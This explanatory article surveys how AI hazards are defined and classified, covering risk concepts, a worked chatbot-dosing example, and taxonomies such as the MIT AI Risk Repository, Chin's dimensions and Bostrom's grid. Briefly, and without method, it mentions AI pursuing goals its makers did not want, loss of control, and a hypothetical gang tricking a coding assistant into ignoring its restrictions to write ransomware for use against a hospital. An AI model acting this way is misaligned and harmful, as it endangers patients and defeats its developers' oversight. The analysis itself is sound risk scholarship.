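# How AI hazards are classified by scope, likelihood and predictability

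## What are a risk and a hazard?

A risk is the possibility of losing something of value, and a hazard is a source of potential harm. Thin ice on a lake is a hazard, and so is a computer program that gives bad medical advice. Researchers, companies and governments sort the hazards of artificial intelligence (AI) by scope (how many people, places and generations a harm would reach), likelihood, and predictability (how well anyone can foresee whether a harm will occur, when, in what form and how large). Many schemes also include severity (how bad the harm is for those it reaches). Regulators use these classes to decide which systems need strict rules, and developers use them to decide which dangers to work on first.

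The vocabulary comes from risk analysis, but risk analysts have never agreed on what "risk" means. Kaplan recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997) that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, appointed a committee to define the word. After four years, the committee gave up and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it clearly. A later committee of the society listed seven acceptable definitions in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018). It separated these definitions from the numbers people use to measure risk, and wrote that none of those numbers is risk itself.

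Part of the trouble is that people use the one word for quite different things. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, separated five common technical senses. Examples about smoking, mostly from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), help to keep them apart:

- an unwanted event that may or may not occur (lung cancer is a risk for smokers);
- the cause of such an event (smoking is a health risk);
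- the probability of the event (a smoker's risk of a life shortened by smoking is about 50%);
- the event's statistical expectation value, which is its probability multiplied by some measure of its severity, often the number of deaths;
- the fact that someone decides with known probabilities, as a gambler does with fair dice, a usage close to the economist Frank Knight's contrast between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty.

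People often switch between these senses of "risk" when they discuss AI. One writer might list "cyberattacks" as an AI risk and another "hacking skill", although the first is an event and the second is its cause. It is clearer to call the cause a hazard, the resulting loss a harm and the probability a likelihood, and to use "risk" for all three together.

### Whose loss, and whose uncertainty

To call risk the possible loss of something of value leaves open whose values count. The definition in ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a set of guidelines from the international standards organisation, is "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO wrote the guidelines for organisations, so the objectives are in the first place an organisation's own. Take a company that sells a medical chatbot. A lawsuit threatens its objectives directly. A patient's injury does so only if the company counts patients'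 safety among its objectives, or fears the lawsuit. A conscientious company will count it, and the guidelines do tell managers to deal with the people whom their decisions affect, but the definition alone does not require it. (The wording may change: ISO has a third edition in draft.)

The sociologist Eugene Rosa defined a risk as a situation or event in which something of human value, including humans themselves, is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's plans, so the patient's health is at stake whether or not the company cares about it. It seems the better starting point for AI, because many of the people who stand to lose from an AI system never chose to use it. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, made the same observation about liquefied natural gas plants. Their neighbours mostly have the risk imposed on them, whereas people who eat a lot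 of saturated fat have more choice about their risk. For that reason, Shrader-Frechette treated who gets to define and evaluate a risk as an ethical question.

Whether an outcome counts as a loss depends on what it is compared with. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe an heir who will receive either $1 million or $2 million, depending on the result of an audit. They argued that the heir is uncertain but hardly faces a risk, because risk requires both uncertainty and some kind of damage. ISO's definition can still cover the heir, since it counts any deviation from the expected, good or bad, as an effect. And an heir who had already agreed to buy a house for $1.5 million would consider $1 million a loss. Similarly, whether slower wage growth caused by AI is a harm depends on whether the comparison is with today's wages or with the wages people would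 otherwise have had.

The uncertainty in a risk may exist in the world or in the mind of the person assessing it. Rosa (1998), in *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk*, took the realist position that a risk exists whether or not anyone knows of it. Ordinary speech gives this some support. A walker who cannot tell whether a grass snake is poisonous is uncertain, but is not at risk of poisoning, because grass snakes have no poison.

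Kaplan and Garrick also used a snake as an example, a rattlesnake that someone in Los Angeles had put in a man's mailbox. If asked, the man would have said that reaching inside was not risky, while people who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Kaplan and Garrick concluded that risk is relative to the observer, and that any "absolute risk" is somebody else's perceived risk. A realist can answer that the man was wrong about the risk.

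Aven and Renn (2009), in *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, raised a more practical objection to Rosa's definition. They argued that if a risk is a state of the world, nobody can call it high or low, or use it to compare two courses of action. They proposed to define risk by how uncertain an activity's consequences are and how severe they would be for the things that people value. After Rosa objected, Aven and Renn (2010), in *Response to Professor Eugene Rosa's viewpoint to our paper*, agreed that keeping what exists apart from what people know is attractive, but they still thought that Rosa's way of doing it caused conceptual difficulties that their definition avoids.

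One can keep most of what Rosa wanted by treating hazards as real and probabilities as the assessor's judgments. The snake is in the mailbox, and the fault is in the chatbot, whatever anyone believes. "One in a thousand" is a conclusion that somebody has drawn from evidence, though that doesn't make it a matter of taste. Kaplan and Garrick adopted the physicist E. T. Jaynes's view that two people with the same total background knowledge must assign the same probabilities. Real experts seldom have the same background knowledge, so one of the descriptions of risk that Aven and colleagues offer includes it. Alongside the consequences and a measure of uncertainty, the assessor records the knowledge behind both and how strong it is. This record distinguishes an assessor who puts a harm at 1% after ten thousand trials from one who gives the same figure on a hunch.

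### Scenario, likelihood, consequence

Kaplan and Garrick gave the definition that quantitative risk analysts still build on. To ask about a risk, they argued, is to ask what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. One set of answers makes a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure *x* of the damage. The risk *R* is the whole list of triplets:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

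In a later talk, Kaplan filled in one line of such a list. The scenario is a fire or explosion, the likelihood is 0.01%, and the consequences are $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and some embarrassment. Adding up these consequences requires first deciding what an injury is worth in dollars. Kaplan and Garrick formally define a hazard as the same kind of list without the likelihoods, containing only the scenarios and their consequences.

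Analysts often reduce the list to a single number, the expected loss, by multiplying each probability by its damage and adding the results. This use of "risk" entered the field with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American study of nuclear accidents, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. Kaplan and Garrick thought "probability times consequence" a misleading definition and preferred "probability *and* consequence". The product can be the same for a rare disaster and a common nuisance. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $100,000 and a 1-in-10 chance of losing $100 both have an expected loss of $10, but a shopkeeper with no insurance would be unwise to treat them alike.

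"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" represents risk as a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. To draw it, an assessor orders the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. The curve also gives the expected loss, but you can't tell much from this average about the tail, the extreme and improbable end where the disasters are. Because assessors are usually unsure how often each scenario would occur, the paper uses a family of curves, each with a level of confidence. For instance, the assessor is 90% confident that the true frequency does not exceed the one on the 90% curve.

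A single figure is still useful to people who have to choose between risks. Two risk curves can cross, and then nobody can say which risk is larger without a rule for weighing frequent small losses against rare large ones. Kaplan and Garrick showed how to compute a figure by first scoring how bad each level of damage is, but they rejected the idea that the figure is the risk, because the calculation involves a "great loss of information". Aven and colleagues are a little more permissive. They hold that expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for the risk to an individual, but not otherwise.

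A list of scenarios is also always incomplete, as critics of the Reactor Safety Study had pointed out, because things can go wrong in infinitely many ways. Kaplan and Garrick therefore added a line called "other" for everything no one has thought of, and asked what probability the evidence supports for it. They noted that there is always some evidence, because nothing in that category has happened yet. If it had, it would have its own line. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, can then be used to account for all the years of operation in which nothing of the kind occurred. This is a fair answer for reactors with a long operating record, but an AI model released last month has such a short record that "other" could be most of the risk.

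### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished risk from hazard and expressed risk as hazard divided by safeguards. In their example, the ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small on the *Queen Elizabeth*. They also counted awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is in less danger from it.

People who study natural disasters divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. If the hazard is a volcanic eruption, exposure is how many people, buildings and other assets it can reach, and vulnerability is how badly those would fare if it reached them. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) applies this division to AI. The division is useful mainly because each component has its own remedies. Nobody can stop a volcano from erupting, but a government can reduce exposure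 by refusing building permits on its slopes, and reduce vulnerability by building shelters and planning evacuations. With technology, people can often reduce the hazard too, as several countries did by banning asbestos. Closing a cracked bridge reduces exposure, and installing a spam filter reduces a computer user's vulnerability.

One of the formulas in Aven and colleagues' glossary joins the components by multiplication (the upright bar means "given"):

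$$P(\text{hazard}) \times P(\text{exposure} \mid \text{hazard}) \times E[\text{damage} \mid \text{hazard and exposure}]$$

Here *P* is a probability and *E* is an expected amount. Because the factors are multiplied, a fault poses no risk if any of them is zero, for example if it reaches nobody or cannot hurt anyone it reaches.

Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that a medical chatbot gives a dangerously wrong dose in 1 of every 1,000 answers about doses. In a country of 10 million people, 2% of the population, or 200,000 people, each ask it one such question in a year. Of those who get a wrong answer, 5% act on it and are harmed, while the others notice the mistake, ask a pharmacist or avoid harm by luck. The expected harm to a randomly chosen resident is 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.05, or one injury per million people a year. For the whole country, it is 10 injuries a year.

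| What changes | Wrong answers | People who ask | Share of misinformed users who are hurt | Expected injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 1 in 1,000 | 200,000 | 5% | 10 |
| A phone maker builds the chatbot into its handsets | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Most users are frail and have no doctor to ask | 1 in 1,000 | 200,000 | 20% | 40 |
| A pharmacist checks doses before anyone takes them | 1 in 1,000 | 200,000 | 0.5% | 1 |
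| The developer removes nine errors in ten | 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 | 5% | 1 |
| The developer removes nine errors in ten and the phone maker adopts the chatbot | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 5% | 10 |

The first four rows describe the same chatbot with the same fault, so the hazard is identical, but the risk ranges from 1 to 100 injuries a year. In the last row, the developer has made the chatbot ten times more accurate, yet as many people get hurt as in the first row.

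The pharmacist and the better program both reduce the figure to 1, but safety engineers would not consider them equally good. They prefer to remove a hazard where they can, for example by using materials that do not burn instead of installing fire extinguishers, because something nobody anticipated can always trigger a hazard that remains. The pharmacist, for instance, may fall ill. A developer could remove the hazard altogether by making the chatbot decline every question about doses, but users would then lose the 999 correct answers in every 1,000. Deciding whether that is worthwhile means weighing benefits as well as risks. Kaplan and Garrick held that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that a rational person accepts one only for the benefits that come with it.

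The multiplication can go wrong in at least two ways. The first is that people may forget that the factors are conditional. Suppose a tenth of the population is frail, and a wrong dose would hurt 32% of frail people who received it but only 2% of everyone else. The national average is then the 5% used above. But frail people have more reason to ask about medicines. If they make up half of the users, the right figure is 17%, and the chatbot injures 34 people a year instead of the 10 calculated from the national average. The glossary's formula helps prevent this mistake because it uses the damage among those whom the hazard reaches.

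The other problem is Kaplan and Garrick's general objection to multiplying probability by harm, which is that very different risks can have the same product. If the chatbot's errors fall at random, the country will see between 4 and 17 injuries in about 39 years out of 40. If the chatbot is instead normally perfect, but each year has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a botched update that makes all its answers about doses wrong, the expected number of injuries is still 10 a year. In almost every year nobody is hurt, but in the bad year 10,000 people are. Engineers see a similar pattern in safety valves. If three valves each fail one time in a thousand, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion only if their failures are independent, and one fire can destroy all the valves in a factory hall. Copies of a single AI model can also fail together, because they share the same faults.

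### Whether probability and severity are enough

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Zanotti and colleagues argue that this definition is not enough for assessing and reducing AI risks, because systems can be dangerous for different reasons. With a program that looks for skin cancer, the concern is the hazard, because a missed tumour can kill. With a recommender system, the software that picks the next video or advertisement, the concern is exposure. It reaches almost everyone who goes online, so modest effects on privacy, addiction or manipulation occur on a massive scale, and an assessor who considers only what happens when the system fails may overlook them. With a social robot in a care home, the concern is vulnerability, because its users are old, or in other settings children, even though it reaches few people and its typical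 mistake is a breach of manners. Exposure can also extend well beyond a system's users, as with the greenhouse gases from the energy that AI systems consume.

Their case is strongest for general-purpose systems such as large language models, the text-producing models behind most chatbots, because people use them in ways the developers did not anticipate. Developers cannot reduce a hazard they have not identified, but they can still release the system to a limited number of people at first, watch what happens, and give priority to protecting those who are easiest to deceive or hurt. Zanotti and colleagues acknowledge that a small trial may miss harms that appear only when a whole society uses the system, while a larger trial puts more people at risk.

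The best reply is that the definition already includes exposure and vulnerability, because it uses the probability of a *harm* and not of a fault. Before the chatbot injures a patient, it has to make an error, the patient has to be among its users, and the patient has to act on what it wrote. If severity means the total harm, it also includes the number of victims. An assessor who had never heard of exposure or vulnerability, but who worked out the probability of injury properly, would also arrive at 10 injuries a year. Aven and colleagues define vulnerability in a way that fits this reply, as risk conditional on the source of the risk having occurred, so it is the same idea calculated from a later starting point. Zanotti and colleagues more or less accept the point in a footnote, where they call their division an additional analysis that makes it easier to reduce risks, and not a competing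 definition.

The reply is right about definitions, but part of the complaint still applies in practice. Someone who grades a product before it goes on sale can measure its error rate but can only guess how many people will use it and who they will be. They can easily end up grading the fault and calling the result a grade of the harm. Knowing the probability and severity of a harm is also little help to a regulator deciding whether to ask for a more accurate chatbot, a smaller release or a pharmacist, which correspond to different columns in the table.

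The division is not always clear. Kaplan and Garrick left likelihood out of the hazard, whereas disaster researchers often count the frequency of eruptions as part of it, so the chatbot's error rate could be treated as part of the hazard or separately from it. Some cases also fit more than one component. For example, a recommender system may learn which users buy on impulse and aim its suggestions at them. Zanotti and colleagues attribute that risk to exposure and vulnerability together, but the aiming could equally be called a hazard. Two assessors could agree on every figure in such a case and still disagree about which component needs fixing.

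## By what dimensions have writers sorted AI hazards?

Most writers sort AI hazards by cause, because knowing how a harm would come about gives some idea of how to prevent it. They divide the causes by who or what acts, whether anyone intends the harm, and when the system becomes dangerous. Others sort hazards by the part of life they affect, such as privacy or employment. No classification has replaced the others, partly because writers designed them for different purposes.

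### Causes of harm

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, sorts the ways an AI system could become dangerous according to whether this happens before or after deployment and which of four causes is responsible. People can make a system dangerous on purpose or by mistake, its environment can do so (a cosmic ray might flip a bit in its memory), or the system can become dangerous independently, for instance by repeatedly improving itself. This gives eight pathways, labelled A to H. Using a chatbot to write fake news for political gain belongs to path B, which covers systems made dangerous on purpose after deployment.

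Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) considered only worldwide disasters in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) describes their two dimensions as the level of AI and the kind of agency. The level may be narrow, young or mature, ranging roughly from task-specific programs to systems far beyond human ability. Agency may belong to humans, to the AI, to the relationship between the two, to many agents or to nobody. Turchin and Denkenberger argued that different catastrophes dominate at each level, so a safeguard that works at one level may be useless at the next. For example, a narrow program might help a terrorist, but it cannot plan to seize power.

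People who discuss AI policy often use a simpler division into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both terms direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misused the system or the system misbehaved, though the causes may go back much further. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning how AI changes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation shapes AI. For example, if AI makes it much easier to find an enemy's hidden nuclear weapons, each side has less confidence that it could retaliate after an attack, and more reason to strike early in a crisis. War could follow even if nobody misused the AI and it worked perfectly.

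Structure is more a way of looking at a hazard than a third kind of hazard. Almost any accident has structural causes if traced back far enough. For example, a company may have tested its product too briefly because a rival was about to release one. Structure is therefore worth considering in every case, but it is awkward as a category.

All the same, later writers have made it into one. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of the textbook AI Safety Atlas, Grey and Segerie (2025) divide causes into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do harm. In misalignment, the AI pursues something its makers did not want. Systemic effects, such as mass unemployment, emerge as AI spreads through society, without any one person intending them. (The International AI Safety Report uses three similar categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.)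 Grey and Segerie cross the causes with three levels of severity: individual and local, catastrophic, and existential.

Their causes leave no obvious place for a common hazard, a program that makes a mistake. If a program that looks for skin cancer misses a tumour, nobody has misused it, it has no goal that conflicts with its makers' goal, and the error does not come from AI's spread through society. Grey and Segerie instead call accidents a "risk amplifier", something that makes every kind of risk worse, and put competition between developers and corporate indifference in the same group.

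EU law uses "systemic" differently, for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) follows the legal definition and lists 13 categories of such risks, drawn from 86 academic documents. They include loss of control over AI, and AI that makes biological or nuclear weapons more effective. Grey and Segerie would put loss of control under misalignment and a terrorist's biological weapon under misuse.

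### Near-term and long-term

Another familiar division is by time. People who work on "near-term" issues study matters such as biased hiring programs, and people who work on "long-term" issues study matters such as AI that escapes human control. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that these labels merge four separate questions:

- Capabilities: does the concern involve AI systems that exist now, or much more advanced ones?
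- Impacts: would the effects come soon, or far in the future?
- Certainty: are the effects well understood, or speculative?
- Extremity: does the researcher care about effects of every size, or mainly about very large ones?

A hazard's position on one dimension need not match its position on the others. One example is the worry that today's recommender systems will slowly weaken democracy over several decades. The capabilities already exist, but the main impacts are distant, the evidence is uncertain and the harm could be extreme. A researcher with this worry fits neither camp, and Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that a debate between two camps would neglect such questions.

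The four answers arguably tend to go together, because the effects of systems that nobody has built yet lie in the future and are hard to predict. The short label is therefore somewhat informative. But it goes out of date when developers build a system that used to be hypothetical. The hazard then changes from long-term to near-term on the question of capabilities, while its possible size stays the same. A reader who took "near-term" to mean "modest and well understood" would misjudge the hazard.

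Something like this division persists between research communities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. It found that the ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers mainly tried to anticipate dangers from AI's capabilities. Both groups raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field's positions and combined the two fields' concerns. It classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged and only 59 papers as building bridges between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, which seems too strong for most of these papers. A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, and a technical paper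 may have no reason to.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The most thorough attempt to bring the schemes together is the AI Risk Repository, a public database meant as a common index and maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) explains that writers on AI often use the same name for different risks and different names for the same risk. "Privacy", for example, may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

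In April 2024 the team searched a database of academic publications and seven preprint servers. Adding references, citations and experts' suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts using software that learned from their decisions and ranked the records most likely to be relevant first. They planned to stop once they had met four conditions, including that the last 50 records had contained nothing relevant. This saved them from screening 9,343 records, but they nearly missed one of four papers they already considered essential, which was still several thousand places down the list. They switched to a different machine-learning model, which put the paper among its first two suggestions.

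The reviewers read 91 documents in full and accepted 43. To qualify, a document had to be in English and propose its own classification of AI risks across several industries and several kinds of risk. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version dates to August 2024, and three later rounds of additions brought the total to 74 documents by December 2025.

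The team copied 1,725 risks word for word from these documents. These are not all separate dangers, because an entry may be a broad category or one of its subcategories, and different frameworks list many of the same things. Some frameworks are also closely related, such as those in three successive papers by Weidinger and colleagues on language models and similar systems.

Slattery and colleagues then developed categories by trying to code a sample of risks with an existing scheme, revising the categories where risks did not fit, and repeating the process. They found that some frameworks dealt with causes and others with effects, and that neither kind could be fitted into the other, so they built two taxonomies.

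Slattery and colleagues started their classification of causes from Yampolskiy's grid. The coders found "cause" too broad, and noticed that they used "environment" only when a risk had no actor. They replaced both with a question about which actor was responsible. One expert then pointed out that an AI system can be a tool, as a gun is, so they changed "actor" to "entity". The final causal taxonomy classifies each risk using three questions, which Slattery and colleagues had enough information to answer for 1,480 risks.

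| Question | Answers, with share of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| Intent: is the harm an expected outcome of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing: when does the risk occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

"Other" includes risks that arise from people and AI together, risks that fit both main answers, and risks described too vaguely to classify. The two most common combinations account for only about a third of the risks. In 18% of cases, a human intentionally causes harm after deployment, as in misuse, and in 14%, an AI unintentionally causes harm after deployment, as in an accident.

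The coders recorded how each author presented a risk, so their counts do not show that AI systems cause slightly more harm than people do. The same case can be presented in two ways. "The hiring program rejects qualified women" makes the AI the cause, while "the company trained the program on biased records" makes humans the cause. For unfair discrimination, the coders recorded AI as the cause in 71% of the entries and humans in 13%, although people choose the data, build the programs and decide to use them.

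Sorting hazards by intent raises a similar difficulty. Among risks in which an AI pursues goals that conflict with human ones, 52% count as intentional, because the harm is an expected result of the AI pursuing its goal. The developers did not intend the harm, so Grey and Segerie would describe the same hazard as one that arises despite good human intentions.

To classify risks by their effects, the team began with the six areas in a taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues (2022). Many risks did not fit, especially those from AI systems that fail or pursue their own goals, so the team added a seventh area. The resulting domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains.

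| Domain | Subdomains | Share of coded risks | Share of frameworks that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality | 5% | 47% |
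| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and targeted manipulation | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human effort; competition between developers; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
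| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI with conflicting goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; interactions between several AI agents | 26% | 78% |

The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and no framework covers more than 20. Only 3% include AI welfare, and 7% include risks from several AI agents interacting. Slattery and colleagues conclude that most frameworks give only a partial view. A company that used one as a checklist could easily overlook a risk.

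The average framework covers two thirds of the taxonomy's seven domains but only a third of its subdomains, so the frameworks look less complete when the field is divided more finely. The team designed the taxonomy to fit every risk that anyone had listed, so any single document was likely to fall short of it. Some frameworks were not meant to be complete, such as one on interactions between AI agents, which covers a single subdomain.

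The shares measure how much attention writers give to a hazard, not how dangerous it is. The repository does not record severity or likelihood, but a later Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds, used the 24 subdomains to collect judgements of both.

### Chin's dimensions and the aspects of a system

Chin wanted to describe each hazard in a way that would suggest what to do about it. The approach borrows from psychiatry, where some clinicians supplement diagnostic categories with ratings along several dimensions. Chin applied seven dimensions to six catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, environmental damage, and sudden and gradual loss of control.

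| Dimension | Possible values | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Whether the harm is misuse or an accident |
| Competency | Competent or incompetent | Whether the AI succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both | How far the AI acts on its own |
| Polarity | Single-agent or multi-agent | Whether one can trace the harm to one agent |
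| Linearity | Linear or non-linear | Whether harm follows a direct path or emerges from feedback and cascades |
| Reach | Internalised or externalised | Whether the harm stays with those involved in the activity or spills over to others |
| Order | First or second | Whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect |

Competency separates hazards that arise when a model fails at its task from those that arise when it succeeds, which many schemes combine. A better model would reduce the risk of a medical chatbot giving the wrong dose, but would increase the risk of a terrorist getting accurate instructions. Order distinguishes the steps in a chain of events. In Chin's example, automation causes mass unemployment (first order), which causes political instability (second order).

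Chin suggests precautions for most values of these dimensions. If the harm is intentional, developers can check who their customers are. If it is non-linear, engineers should analyse the whole system and not just its parts, because small faults that are harmless on their own can combine into a disaster.

The values are not always easy to assign. Chin rates the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as internalised, which Chin defines as harm that stays mostly with those directly involved in the activity. That seems not to fit a released pathogen, since most of its victims would have had no part in making it. Perhaps Chin had the attacker's chosen targets in mind, but another reader of the same definition could reasonably choose the opposite value.

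The AI version of probabilistic risk assessment, a method in which engineers trace how faults lead to accidents and estimate their probabilities, uses a scheme with yet another purpose. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* is for assessors who are examining a particular system and want to find hazards that an improvised list would miss. It divides the system and its surroundings into "aspects" of four kinds:

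- capabilities, such as reasoning and the use of software tools;
- domain knowledge, such as biology or software engineering;
- affordances, meaning the ways in which the system can interact with its environment, such as its access to other programs;
- impact domains, where the harm finally occurs, which cover individuals, society and the biosphere.

The taxonomy has five levels, from these four categories down to individual hazards. An assessor can work forwards from a capability to the harm it might cause, or backwards from a harm to whatever would make it possible. PRA for AI allows a cluster of related hazards to belong to several aspects at once.

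### One hazard under four schemes

Suppose a criminal gang tricks an AI coding assistant into writing ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The gang uses it against a hospital network. Doctors cannot open patients' records, surgeons postpone operations and ambulances have to go elsewhere. The table shows how each scheme's definitions apply to this case.

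| Scheme | Classification of the attack | What it brings out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse, with individual or local severity | The gang's intent and the size of the harm | The hospital's poor defences |
| AI Risk Repository | Human, intentional, after deployment; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Similar risks in other frameworks | Severity, likelihood and the developer's earlier choices |
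| Chin | Intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, externalised, first-order | The AI worked well, and outsiders suffered | The size of the harm and the hospital's poor defences |
| PRA for AI | Software tools and engineering knowledge; weak access control; harm to people's bodies and to social infrastructure | Several places to intervene | The gang and its motive |

Grey and Segerie list AI-generated malware as an example of misuse and mention it again under catastrophic risks, where it cripples a nation's financial system or infrastructure. A gang could use almost the same program against one hospital or a thousand, so severity in their scheme depends on the target and the extent of the damage as well as on the hazard.

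The attack is typical of its subdomain in the repository, where writers present 76% of risks as caused by humans, 85% as intentional and 89% as occurring after deployment. But the attack also involves extortion, which belongs with fraud and manipulation. The gang tricked the assistant into ignoring its restrictions, which is an attack on an AI system, and the assistant's ability to write such software is a dangerous capability. The incident therefore fits four subdomains in three domains, and a coder has to choose the most relevant. "After deployment" might also mislead a developer into thinking nothing could have been done earlier, when the company could have tested the assistant's hacking skill before releasing it.

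The classification on Chin's dimensions depends on how far the assessor follows the scenario, so the assessor has to choose an end point before assigning values. If diverted ambulances overwhelm the neighbouring hospitals, and those hospitals divert patients in turn, the path is no longer linear. If people later avoid treatment because they no longer trust hospitals with their records, that is a second-order harm.

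PRA for AI's scheme is the best of the four for finding safeguards because, like the division into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, it includes both the assistant's properties and the infrastructure that the attack damages. But its four categories describe the system and its surroundings, so it covers the gang only indirectly, as someone the access controls should have stopped. The repository's three causal questions would be more useful to a police force.

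None of the classifications explains why the hospital was so easy to attack. The hospital may have put off replacing old computers because it spent its budget on staff, or the developer may have cut its testing short to keep up with a competitor. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to look for these causes further back, but an assessor who has filed the attack under misuse can easily stop before reaching them.

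### Do coders agree, and does overlap matter?

A classification is less useful as a common language if two people who apply it to the same risk get different answers. Slattery and colleagues, who compiled the largest collection, have not measured how often that happens. One reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with colleagues where necessary, and the team acknowledges that it has not tested whether independent users could sort new risks reliably. They report 91% agreement between two reviewers, but that was in a trial where the pair judged whether 23 articles were relevant, which did not involve coding risks.

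The closest thing to a test used a language model as the second coder. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the definitions of the seven domains and asked it to classify the risks in an earlier version of the repository. Its answers matched the human codes 83% of the time, while always choosing the largest domain would have matched about a quarter of the time. The test did not cover the 24 subdomains, where agreement would probably be lower.

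Rao and colleagues judged that many of the mismatches were not really errors. One entry concerned AI-generated content that spreads false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The repository listed it under discrimination and toxicity, while GPT-4o labeled it misinformation, and either category is defensible. Another entry described a system used for a purpose its creators did not intend. GPT-4o labeled this malicious misuse. Rao and colleagues thought that reasonable too, but an unintended use can be innocent.

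When the same researchers classified risks that developers had described, GPT-4o agreed with a human coder on 84% of a sample of 50. Yet when they reviewed the labels in their finished catalogue, they judged fewer than 1% to be wrong. Part of the gap probably arises because, where categories overlap, a reviewer can accept a label they would not have chosen themselves.

The creators of these schemes acknowledge the overlap and mostly defend it. Slattery and colleagues write that their domains are not mutually exclusive. Grey and Segerie say that most real risks combine several causes, but that they keep their categories because they help to explain the subject. This defence is a good one when the aim is to find hazards, because a safety team loses only a little time if it finds the same hazard under two headings, but may never consider a hazard that has no heading.

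The defence doesn't work for counting, because the repository puts each risk in only one domain and its percentages therefore depend on how coders settle the overlaps. Misinformation looks like the least discussed domain, with 5% of risks, partly because the repository puts deliberate disinformation under malicious actors, in a subdomain that also covers surveillance and accounts for 6% of risks. If the team moved that subdomain to misinformation, the literature would be unchanged, but misinformation would rise to about 11% and malicious actors would fall from 16% to about 10%.

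Large differences can remain even when hazards are sorted differently. Rao and colleagues used the shared categories to compare the risks that developers describe, the risks that researchers list, and 869 real incidents, mostly known from news reports. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias and model limitations. Researchers gave more space to governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for fewer than 15% of the incidents. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share, and both groups had given them too little attention. News reports are a biased sample, since a scam is more likely to be reported than a slow loss of human agency, so the comparison is better evidence of what developers and researchers overlooked than of what they should have left out.

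This kind of search can show that frameworks omit a risk only if the risk already has a category. According to its records, the repository still had no category for risks from interactions among AI agents after its first three rounds of revision. The team added one later and could then report that 93% of frameworks omit those risks.

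## How are the scope and severity of harm graded?

A hazard's name gives little idea of how much harm it could do. The AI Risk Repository puts a cyberattack on one shop and a cyberattack on a continent's power grid in the same subdomain. Assessors tell such cases apart by grading the scope and severity of the harm. Some grade the two separately, while others combine them into a single scale with levels such as "minor" and "catastrophic".

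### Bostrom's grid

The best-known scheme that grades scope and severity separately is a grid in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). It sorts risks by the size of the group at risk (personal, local or global) and by how badly they would affect each member (endurable or terminal), which gives six cells. Car theft is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom called the global, terminal cell existential risk.

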